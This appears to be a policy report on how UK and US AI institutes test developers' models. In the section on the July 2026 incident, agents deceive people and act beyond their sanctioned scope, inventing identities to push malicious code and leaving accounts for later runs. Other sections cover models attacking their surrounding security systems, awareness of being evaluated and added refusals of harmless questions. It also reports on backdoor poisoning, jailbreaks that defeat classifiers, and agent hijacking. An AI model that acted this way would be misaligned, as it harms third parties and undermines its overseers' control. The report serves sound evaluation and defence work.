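This conflicts less with the 2025 result than it may seem, because the documents were only about 200 tokens long, so 2,500 of them contain about as many tokens as the original 250. But it does show that a more complex behaviour, followed by realistic training, takes far more poison to plant. The lower-dose runs do not show a constant count across model sizes either. The same 50,000 documents, with the other trigger, gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained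 on an amount of text suited to its size. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 20.8% may be noise. Nobody can yet say from public evidence how many documents it would take to plant a dangerous behaviour in a frontier model.

Other work also suggests that larger models are no harder to poison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one in a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a poisoning attack that can survive defences applied to the data, and that worked for a larger share of its targets in a 27-billion-parameter model than in the 12- and 4-billion-parameter versions. Both papers concern fine-tuning, where the attacker needs access to data that developers guard more closely than text collected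 from the web.

The percentage of poisoned data still matters for harm that doesn't involve a trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how much a model's ordinary writing suffers when a given share of its training text is corrupt. The damage followed a curve as the poisoned share changed, and that curve shifted with model size and training progress. Developers can therefore use percentages when they are concerned about general quality, but should count poisoned documents when they are concerned about backdoors.

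### What a defender can do

Filtering is harder because the attack depends on how many poisoned documents remain in the training data. In the 2025 study, 100 documents failed and 250 worked. If a poisoner plants 250, a filter that catches 60% of them leaves 100 and the attack fails. To leave the same 100, the filter has to catch 96% of 2,500 documents or 99.6% of 25,000, and writing more documents is easy for the poisoner. Hu and colleagues therefore say that filters would need near-perfect recall, meaning that they must miss almost nothing, and consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

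Mavroudis told Fortune (2025) that companies should treat their data as manufacturers treat their supply chains, by verifying sources, filtering more aggressively and testing harder after training. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that companies keep the details of their filters secret even inside the firm, so that an attacker cannot practise against them. It also suggests taking extra care with data generated midway through training.

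Some researchers are trying to neutralise or detect backdoors after poisoning has occurred. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes a training method that neutralises a backdoor without requiring knowledge of its trigger or behaviour, which would address the weakness in the German-to-English test above. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides deliberately poisoned models so that others can test detection methods without seeing the training data. Defenders using ToxScreen know what the attacker wanted the model to do, so their task is still easier than the one a developer would face.

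### Who did what

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of AISI and Oxford ran the experiments that led to the idea that the number of poisoned documents matters, not their percentage of the training data. Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, then designed and ran the 72-model experiment with advice from Carlini and Erik Jones, both of Anthropic. Alexandra Souly of AISI ran most of the Pythia and fine-tuning experiments, and Robert Kirk of AISI led the writing.

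The central idea therefore seems to have come from outside the developer, and the developer's staff tested it at a scale that outsiders would have struggled to reach. The 72 runs used about 5.2 trillion training tokens in total. The nine largest models account for almost half of those tokens and around 70% of the computing, since larger models need more computing per token. The outsiders used less computing by training an existing open model for short stretches.

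Souly and colleagues credit Baskerville, a publicly funded computer at the University of Birmingham, for the Pythia work. They also acknowledge Isambard-AI in Bristol, which is funded by DSIT, AISI's parent department. They do not say who supplied the computing for the 72 models, but Rando ran them, so Anthropic probably did.

The 72 models were made for the study, and the others belonged to EleutherAI, Meta and OpenAI. None was a version of Claude, Anthropic's commercial model. The researchers planted backdoors in one of OpenAI's models through a service that any customer could buy, but OpenAI had no author on the paper.

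The institutions' public accounts are less exact about credit. Anthropic's account and the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* both name Anthropic, AISI and the Turing Institute as partners. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a post by Davies and Gal (2025) for Oxford's machine-learning group OATML, adds OATML as a fourth. Davies and Gal both also work at AISI. With so many people holding two positions, it is hard to separate AISI's contribution exactly from Oxford's.

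### What developers did with the finding

Anthropic clearly reached the first two degrees of uptake, acknowledging the research and trying the method. It published its own account of the study, and its staff ran the main experiment, though on research models rather than a product.

The closest thing to a further step is a paper from April 2026. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on the kind of filter that Anthropic trains to screen requests and answers. It found that a small, constant number of poisoned examples could plant a backdoor in the filter, however large its training set. Bowers belonged to Anthropic's fellows programme and the other authors included Anthropic staff, so six months after the AISI study, people at Anthropic were investigating the same question in one of the company's own safeguards.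 The paper is not evidence that Anthropic changed how it collects or checks the data for its filters.

As of November 2026, no system card, data-filtering policy or safety framework from Anthropic or any other developer was known to cite the study, and no developer had publicly said that it changed its filtering because of the study. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that removed information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. It does not count as uptake because it appeared in August 2025, two months before the poisoning study, and had a different purpose.

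According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the 2025 International AI Safety Report highlighted the result as a challenge to the intuition that bigger datasets dilute poison. The report is a good way to reach governments and researchers, but it is not a developer's document.

A lack of visible change is not very surprising, even if the study was influential inside Anthropic. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about their data filters. The study also did not provide a new filter, but showed that a threat was more practical than they had thought. The natural response is to spend more on checking data, and system cards seldom mention such spending. This also makes it hard for outsiders to confirm whether the study achieved AISI's stated aim to "spur others to take defensive action".

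It is also uncertain what would have happened without AISI. Rando and Carlini had studied poisoning before, and Anthropic would very likely have kept studying it anyway. AISI and the Turing Institute seem to have added the hypothesis that the number of poisoned documents matters, and the early experiments that justified using a great deal of computing to test it. Somebody at Anthropic might have had the same idea within a year or two, because anyone could have seen the flaw in the earlier 0.1% experiment.

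Joint authorship meant that nobody had to persuade Anthropic to read the result, because its own researchers had produced the main part of it. Two of them were still working on the subject a year later. But Google and OpenAI had to learn about the finding from the paper or the press, and The Independent approached both for comment when it covered the study.

The subject probably also made the collaboration easier. The finding applies to language models in general, so Anthropic risked little embarrassment by putting its name on it. A joint study that found poisoned data in Claude's own training set would have been more useful to Anthropic but much harder to publish.

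## Testing models and safeguards with the developer

The poisoning study used research models, but most of the work that AISI and CAISI do with developers concerns products for customers. Institute staff either measure what a malicious user could do with a new model or try to break its safeguards.

AISI and its American counterpart began by jointly evaluating an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, and AISI published the results in November and December 2024. By the summer of 2025 the institutes were also attacking both companies' safeguards. Most public information about that work comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which the companies published on the same day in September.

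### Access, attack, report, fix, retest

The developer gives the testers access to its system. The testers look for ways past the safeguards and report what worked, the developer fixes the weakness, and the testers try again.

How much testers can learn depends mostly on their access. A tester who uses a chatbot's public website can't tell which safeguard stopped her, and the company may close her account after many failed attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes' staff much more access than the public has.

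| What the testers received | Company that described it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of new safeguards | Both | The company can fix a weakness before the safeguard goes live |
| Models with protections removed | Both | Testers see what the model knows, and can judge how much harmful help an attack recovers |
| Internal rules on forbidden content | Both | Testers know what counts as a breach |
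| Live scores from the classifiers | Anthropic | Testers learn how close a blocked request came to passing |
| The safety monitor's written reasoning | OpenAI | Testers learn why the monitor allowed or blocked something |
| Chosen protections switched off | OpenAI | Testers can examine one layer of defence at a time |
| Account bans switched off | OpenAI | Testers can keep attacking after the system has flagged them |

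A classifier is a separate program that rates how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. OpenAI's safety monitor is a model that reasons in writing about whether a conversation breaks the company's rules. Testers who can read the classifier's score or the monitor's reasoning know what the safeguard misjudged, so they don't have to guess what to try next when a request fails. The developer also knows what to fix.

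Testing one layer at a time matters because layers can share a weakness. Suppose a filter on questions and a filter on answers each miss one harmful exchange in ten. If their failures are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both. If the same disguise makes both filters miss the same exchanges, one in ten still gets through and the second filter adds nothing. Anthropic similarly supplied versions of its system ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences.

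The attacks are partly manual and partly automated. AISI's team at OpenAI combined people who know how to break AI systems with people who know biology, because someone has to judge whether an answer that gets past the safeguards would help a poisoner. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The practice of reporting flaws in AI safeguards borrows from software security, where whoever finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) examined how well this custom suits AI safeguards. It fits imperfectly, because repairing a classifier often means training it further, which doesn't fix a flaw as reliably as correcting a line of code does.

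Retesting matters because a company can easily train a filter to catch the exact text in a report but miss every variation of it. OpenAI says that AISI attacked its prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again, and that the two teams met about once a week. Anthropic says it kept daily communication channels open during critical phases.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's best-documented finding concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's staff used early access to learn how the system was built, and they attacked it again after its release in July 2025. They found two previously unknown security flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had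 logged in.

At first the flaws looked harmless because the product's other protections blocked their use. CAISI's team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The combination got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. CAISI's staff also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws.

OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. This is a clear case of a changed system on the five degrees of uptake. The speed of the fix suggests that the flaws were harder to find than to repair. A conventional security tester might have dismissed them as unexploitable, and a specialist in tricking language models might never have looked for them, so CAISI's mix of skills probably made a difference. Early access did not catch the flaws before launch. The team found them by attacking the released system,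 so customers were probably already using the product.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI's engineers initially thought the flaws were useless, whereas OpenAI attributes that belief to CAISI. OpenAI's account is closer to the event, but it is also more flattering to OpenAI.

### A summer on biological safeguards

AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It looked for universal jailbreaks and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports.

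OpenAI sorted the reports and responded by changing the product's engineering, correcting how it enforced its policies, and training some classifiers further. Some of the reports concerned configuration weaknesses, which could let harmful material enter or leave the product without any filter examining it. These weaknesses show up only when somebody tests the whole product, since each filter may work perfectly on the text that reaches it.

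OpenAI also kept a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks and tested its monitoring system against them as it made improvements. Unlike a bug fix, the set can be reused to test later versions.

OpenAI reports that, in AISI's opinion, the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger. Near the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to develop a universal jailbreak, and they set off many alarms in the process. An ordinary attacker who set off that many would probably lose their account before finishing.

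The testers had special access, and OpenAI says they found some failures that would have been much harder for outsiders to find. Fixing a weakness that only someone with that access could find prevents less harm than the number of reports suggests. But the access helps mainly during the search, and a finished universal jailbreak may work for anyone who copies it. Real attackers also have more time than AISI's team had, and there are many more of them.

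OpenAI also ran three other testing campaigns on the same safeguards, totaling more than 5,000 hours. Some of AISI's dozen reports would surely have reached OpenAI another way, but nobody outside the company can say how many.

### Anthropic rebuilds a safeguard

Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen requests and answers, to test on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found several classes of weakness. Some attacks used planted text to make the classifier misclassify the content. Others encoded a harmful request to disguise it, or hid it inside harmless-looking material. The testers also built a system that improved a weak attack step by step until it became a universal jailbreak.

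Anthropic patched the planted-text weakness and improved its detection of disguised requests. One universal jailbreak encoded harmful conversations in a way that standard detection missed. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguard architecture to address that whole class of attack, rather than just blocking the one jailbreak.

This is the most significant change that either company described. Unlike a patch for one jailbreak, a new architecture should protect against attacks that nobody has written yet, and it is likely to carry over to the next model, since companies seldom rebuild their filters from scratch. However, the evidence for it is a single sentence. Anthropic did not describe either the old or the new design, say when it made the change, or publish a before-and-after measurement. It also credited "government red-teamers" throughout, so outsiders cannot tell whether AISI or CAISI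 found the weakness.

Anthropic also called the institutes' views on evidence, monitoring and rapid response "invaluable", but it did not name any changes it made as a result.

The institutes' own statements add little to the companies' accounts. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a few paragraphs long, confirms that the companies supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and refers readers to the companies' posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same, and credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements". The record of the fixes comes from the companies themselves. Neither institute disputed it, which is some evidence that it is accurate, since both knew what had happened.

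### Whether safeguards have become harder to break

AISI has one measurement of its own that does not rely on a company's claims. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, compared the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The later model took 40 times as much.

The comparison covers certain kinds of malicious request and the models with the strongest safeguards. Protection varied a lot between models, and AISI had found weaknesses in every system it had tested. So the figure shows what a determined company can achieve in six months, but provides little information about the average chatbot. It also does not separate AISI's contribution from the company's other work.

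Strong safeguards in one field did not guarantee strong safeguards in another. In spring 2026, less than a year after the summer of work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, AISI tested GPT-5.5's protections against malicious hacking requests. Its experts found a universal jailbreak that drew forbidden answers to every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

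OpenAI published its own measurements for the next generation. The figures below come from its *Path to Astra* and *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, both from September 2026. SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

| Measure | Who tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused hacking requests that used jailbreaks | OpenAI | 59% | 91.5% |
| Responded safely to severe biological requests | OpenAI | 94.3% | 99.8% |
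| Refused biological requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse | SecureBio | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed harmless biological requests | SecureBio | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra did better than its predecessor on every measure of refusal, whoever ran the test, but it scored 99.8% on OpenAI's test and only 82.9% on SecureBio's. The tests used different questions. OpenAI's followed its own policy, while SecureBio's reflected SecureBio's judgement, so some of the gap is a disagreement about what a model should refuse. A reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would think the problem nearly solved. Astra also refused more harmless questions than its predecessor, as the last row shows.

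Four private firms also tried to jailbreak Astra's safeguards, and none found an attack that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits, and the company says it has put mitigations in place. One measured part of its automated testing used about 200,000 hours of computing, or nearly 23 years on a single high-end AI chip. OpenAI credits Astra's robustness to new training techniques and this sort of testing. The card's section on jailbreak testing lists SecureBio and the four firms as outside testers, but no government institute.

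### Cyber ranges

Capability tests estimate how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed. AISI's most closely watched tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an AI agent has to break into by itself.

*The Last Ones* is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network in which AISI planted a weakness. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026. An early version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed *Cooling Tower*, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens and found that results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could afford more tokens would presumably do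 better.

A developer can use a score on a range to judge how strong its safeguards need to be, and the government can use it to decide what to prepare for, but the score doesn't identify a flaw for the developer to fix.

### The incident of July 2026

The way AISI ran these tests also caused problems. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet.

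AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of an existing range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber filters and left the internet open, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. Both choices were common practice among evaluators. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped the runs within about an hour.

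AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on an alert human.

Seventeen of the actions came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from one of the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine in 43 is not a reliable rate for Mythos 5 because the runs influenced one another. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

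AISI gave several causes for the misbehavior. The task was very hard, a mistake in the instructions led the agent in some runs to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people online. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not tell when an agent understood that its targets were real.

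Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' tools, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, because the institute admitted to embarrassing lapses. It said that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that nobody was watching the runs live.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made those changes by 1 October and could resume most of its work. It also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents.

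The incident matters for the access in the table above because testers learn the most from versions of a model with protections removed, and a developer that shares one depends on the institute to contain it. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents in their own tests that summer, so neither was well placed to criticize AISI. But a company that wanted to give testers less access could now cite the incident as a reason.

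### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

The incident also prompted a new test. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported on simulations that gave the model a chance to do what the agents had done in July. AISI was looking for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. It found that Astra carried them out more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Forkast reports that Astra wrote malicious code and created fake identities, all within the simulation.

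OpenAI had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Path to Astra* called Astra the company's most aligned model to date and far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope. In one test, the models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol attacked them in 56% of trials and Astra in none.

Both results can be right, because OpenAI tempted the model to cheat on the test itself, while AISI looked for attacks on software that other people rely on. Apollo Research found signs that Astra knew it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, Forkast reports, which makes any simulation harder to interpret. Still, AISI's finding is a good example of what an outside tester is for. OpenAI had trained and tested Astra with the summer's incidents in mind, and the model passed OpenAI's test but then did badly on AISI's. OpenAI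 had warned in a 9 September update to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

AISI published the result of its hardest capability test, *Zero Energy*, on 1 December. The test simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. An agent started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of an administrator account. AISI spent five months building the test with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and did not deliberately leave a way in. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

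AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass its hardest cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in twenty, so its rate under these conditions is probably higher. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

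The conditions helped the models in several ways. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). No human defenders were watching the network. One of Windows' main protections for stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also gave the models easier access to internal systems than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks the models could do better with bigger budgets, better tools or a human guide. It called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026).

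Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran every attempt with the internet off, so AISI had at least applied the lesson of July to its own testing.

### Release decisions

Developers have rarely cited an institute's test as a reason for releasing a model or holding it back. In their September 2025 accounts, neither company said that a finding had delayed a launch.

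Astra is the clearest case. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It cited no test by AISI or CAISI in the announcement. The cybersecurity evidence in the system card comes from benchmarks, experiments by OpenAI's own experts, and tests by Irregular, a private security lab. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 vulnerability research challenges and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

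*Zero Energy* could have been useful here because it comes close to OpenAI's definition. The agents received only an objective, and the network was hardened, with the exceptions above. AISI's researchers said the results supported the "Critical" rating for both models, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, this confirmation came three months after the decision.

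The timing was slightly better for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, days before the launch, Diario TI reports. OpenAI did not comment on the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether they affected the release. A few days is enough to confirm a rating a company has already given a model, but hardly enough to redesign and retest a safeguard.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the British government's NCSC, responded to the result at once by telling organisations to reassess their defences and fix weaknesses in exposed systems within hours. He also cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, 2026). Network administrators are the people most likely to change what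 they do because of *Zero Energy*.

### Methods or bugs

Most of what the institutes are known to have given developers through testing was findings, which the companies used to fix specific problems. If the institutes had stopped there, the developers would have had better products but no new ability to find the next weakness.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that the developers also took something more general from this work. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to a class of attack. OpenAI used AISI's jailbreaks to measure how well its monitors worked, and a year later it was routinely checking Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. It did not say whether these included AISI's. If they did, the institute's findings are now in routine use, as part of a test that OpenAI runs on successive models.

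Automated attack systems are the most obvious candidates for a method that passed from the institutes to developers, but there is little evidence that this happened. Anthropic says it is improving its safeguards with a jailbreak that the testers' system produced. That is another finding rather than a method, unless Anthropic also received the system and runs it. By 2026 OpenAI had its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, but had not credited either institute with it. OpenAI had 200,000 chip-hours to spend on attacking one model, so it probably did not need a government to suggest automation.

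The institutes may also have changed how developers work with testers. In 2025 OpenAI did custom engineering so that AISI could see inside its safeguards. In 2026 the four private firms that attacked Astra could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, and OpenAI's internal testers could read the model's reasoning and the company's unpublished policies. Anthropic listed deep access first among the lessons it had learned from the institutes. Private testers may have been asking for the same access for years, so the change may not be due to AISI and CAISI alone. But developers could trust the institutes' staff with unprotected models and weapons-related detail when they could trust few others, so the institutes were a natural group with which to try deeper access. If that has led developers to give other testers deeper access too, it will help outside researchers more than any single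 bug report.

AISI has since applied the same approach to the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI agents, and in July 2026 it described early lessons from attacking them. These monitors are not products, so customers and bug hunters cannot test them from outside. A company that wants an independent assessment of its monitors has to give outside testers access.

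## Passing on outsiders' methods through tools, grants and guidance

Most of the methods described so far came from the institutes' staff or the developers. The doctoral student in Leeds needs an institute to pick up an outsider's method and get it to a company. AISI and CAISI can do this by improving a published test, building a method into free software, funding research, or recommending a practice in guidance. These routes are harder to trace than joint testing, because a company that learns a method from a paper or a software library does not have to say where it found it.

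### Agent hijacking tests

Academics had already built a way to test for agent hijacking, the attack CAISI's staff used against ChatGPT Agent. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, and the security company Invariant Labs published AgentDojo. It gives an AI agent 97 ordinary jobs in simulated email, banking, travel and office-chat accounts, and plants hostile instructions in the material the agent reads. Combining jobs with hostile instructions produces 629 security tests. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise an inbox in which one email tells it to send money to a stranger. The tester records whether the agent did what the attacker wanted and also whether it did its job, since an agent that refused to open any email would avoid this attack but couldn't do the job.

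The US institute used AgentDojo to test agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported the results in January 2025. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack, which the institute's testers developed with this model in mind, succeeded 81% of the time. Testers who ran only the published attacks would have concluded that the model resisted hijacking fairly well.

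The institute also repeated each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Agents do not respond the same way every time, and an attacker can easily send another email. Repetition matters even more for weak attacks. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent tries.

These are improvements to the method, and any developer could copy them. The institute also published its version of AgentDojo in a form that runs in Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. But the best-documented uses of AgentDojo by developers did not go through the institute. In 2025 a team from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich used it to test CaMeL, a defence that keeps untrusted material from changing what the user asked an agent to do. Edoardo Debenedetti, who led that work, had also led AgentDojo, so he took the method to a developer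 himself. Meta used AgentDojo the same year to test its own defence, LlamaFirewall. AgentDojo's uptake is therefore at least "tried" at two developers, and CAISI deserves little credit for either.

The case for CAISI's influence is stronger at OpenAI, where its skill in hijacking led to a product fix. But OpenAI was acting on a finding, and it did not say that it had adopted CAISI's tests. It called the work with CAISI "a preliminary step into a new domain of red-teaming agentic systems" and said it hoped to continue. There is no public evidence that any developer routinely runs the improved version.

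### Safety cases

Safety cases have reached further into a developer's everyday work, though AISI's part in that is harder to establish. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An engineer might start with the claim that a reactor is safe to run, break it into smaller claims (for example, that the cooling system would keep working in a power cut), and attach evidence to each, such as test results for the backup pumps. An inspector who doubts the conclusion can point to the claim or piece of evidence that fails. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues.

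The same structure can apply to an AI model. In November 2026 the evaluation group Apollo Research agreed to check four claims about OpenAI's models. The blogger thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Setting out the claims shows that the third depends heavily on the fourth, because the absence of known attempts would be weak evidence if the company could not detect subversive reasoning.

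AISI took up safety cases in August 2024, when it announced that it would sketch them for models more advanced than any that then existed, focusing on loss of control and autonomy. Two months later *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. According to its list of updates, AISI then published material that developers could reuse: a template for "inability" arguments in November 2024, further papers in February 2025, and an example of a safety case for misuse safeguards in May 2025.

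An inability argument is that a model is safe because it could not cause the harm in question even if it tried. The evidence comes mostly from capability tests, so inability arguments were a sensible place to start in 2024. They do not work for hacking with a model like GPT-6 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every attempt it finished. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards will hold, as in AISI's example from May 2025, or that the model will not misuse its abilities of its own accord. The last argument is the hardest, and OpenAI's safety cases address it directly.

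On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of the process. The team that wants to train a model writes the case, which covers how training avoids teaching bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors for problems. A colleague who did not help write the case then looks for flaws in it and assesses the risk separately, and the team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result,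 and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. If somebody finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company has to begin pausing every affected run.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI says automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model penalized for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to stop writing it down, which would leave the company's monitors with less evidence. OpenAI's guidelines do not cover deployment.

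OpenAI's introduction attributes safety cases to "other safety-critical industries" and mentions aviation and nuclear power. It does not mention AISI, and neither do the two press accounts. OpenAI could have taken the idea from academics, a nuclear safety textbook or a competitor. The forum summary *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), for example, quotes a pledge in Anthropic's safety policy to "develop an affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them.

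OpenAI probably made its requirements stricter because of its own mistakes. In July 2026, during a test, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, dates the stricter requirements to that incident and says that the company has introduced "new processes such as safety cases". This is a stronger claim than in the September text, which called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said a framework to codify the practices was still in progress.

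So the method has at least been tried at OpenAI and is close to being written into policy. The uptake of AISI's own templates is unproven, even at the lowest degree, because OpenAI's introduction does not acknowledge them. AISI may still have had some influence, since its staff met OpenAI's about once a week in the summer of 2025 and may well have discussed safety cases. But those meetings are not enough evidence to credit AISI, because safety cases are a very old idea from another industry.

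A company can also adopt the name of a method without its rigour. Feakins and colleagues, who study safe autonomous systems at the University of York, think that the foundations of AI safety cases need rethinking. A nuclear operator's safety case has to satisfy a regulator that can stop it from running the plant, whereas OpenAI's cases go to its own leaders, its board's safety committee and auditors. OpenAI has said that it will let outside organisations assess the cases during training, internal use and public release, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. That is an improvement, but the assessors cannot stop a training run.

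### Inspect

Software can pass on a method in more detail than a paper because it includes steps that the paper leaves out. AISI released Inspect as open-source software in April 2024. A tester who wants to know whether a model can plan a fraud, for example, has to question it, give it tools, continue the conversation over several turns, and mark the results, sometimes using a second model. Inspect handles these jobs, so the tester can concentrate on designing the test.

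AISI has added to it steadily. In November 2024 the institute published dozens of ready-made evaluations and offered a bounty for new ones. In August 2025 it released a toolkit for sandboxes, the sealed environments in which agents run during tests. That October it released ControlArena, a library for control experiments of the kind Redwood Research showed at the 2023 summit. In June 2026 it made more of its internal tools public in its Engineering Playbook.

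The bounty and the ready-made evaluations are probably the most useful parts for outsiders. If the Leeds student writes her test for Inspect, other testers can run it on different models with the same instructions and scoring. She doesn't have to persuade each of them to rebuild it from her description, which people rarely do accurately.

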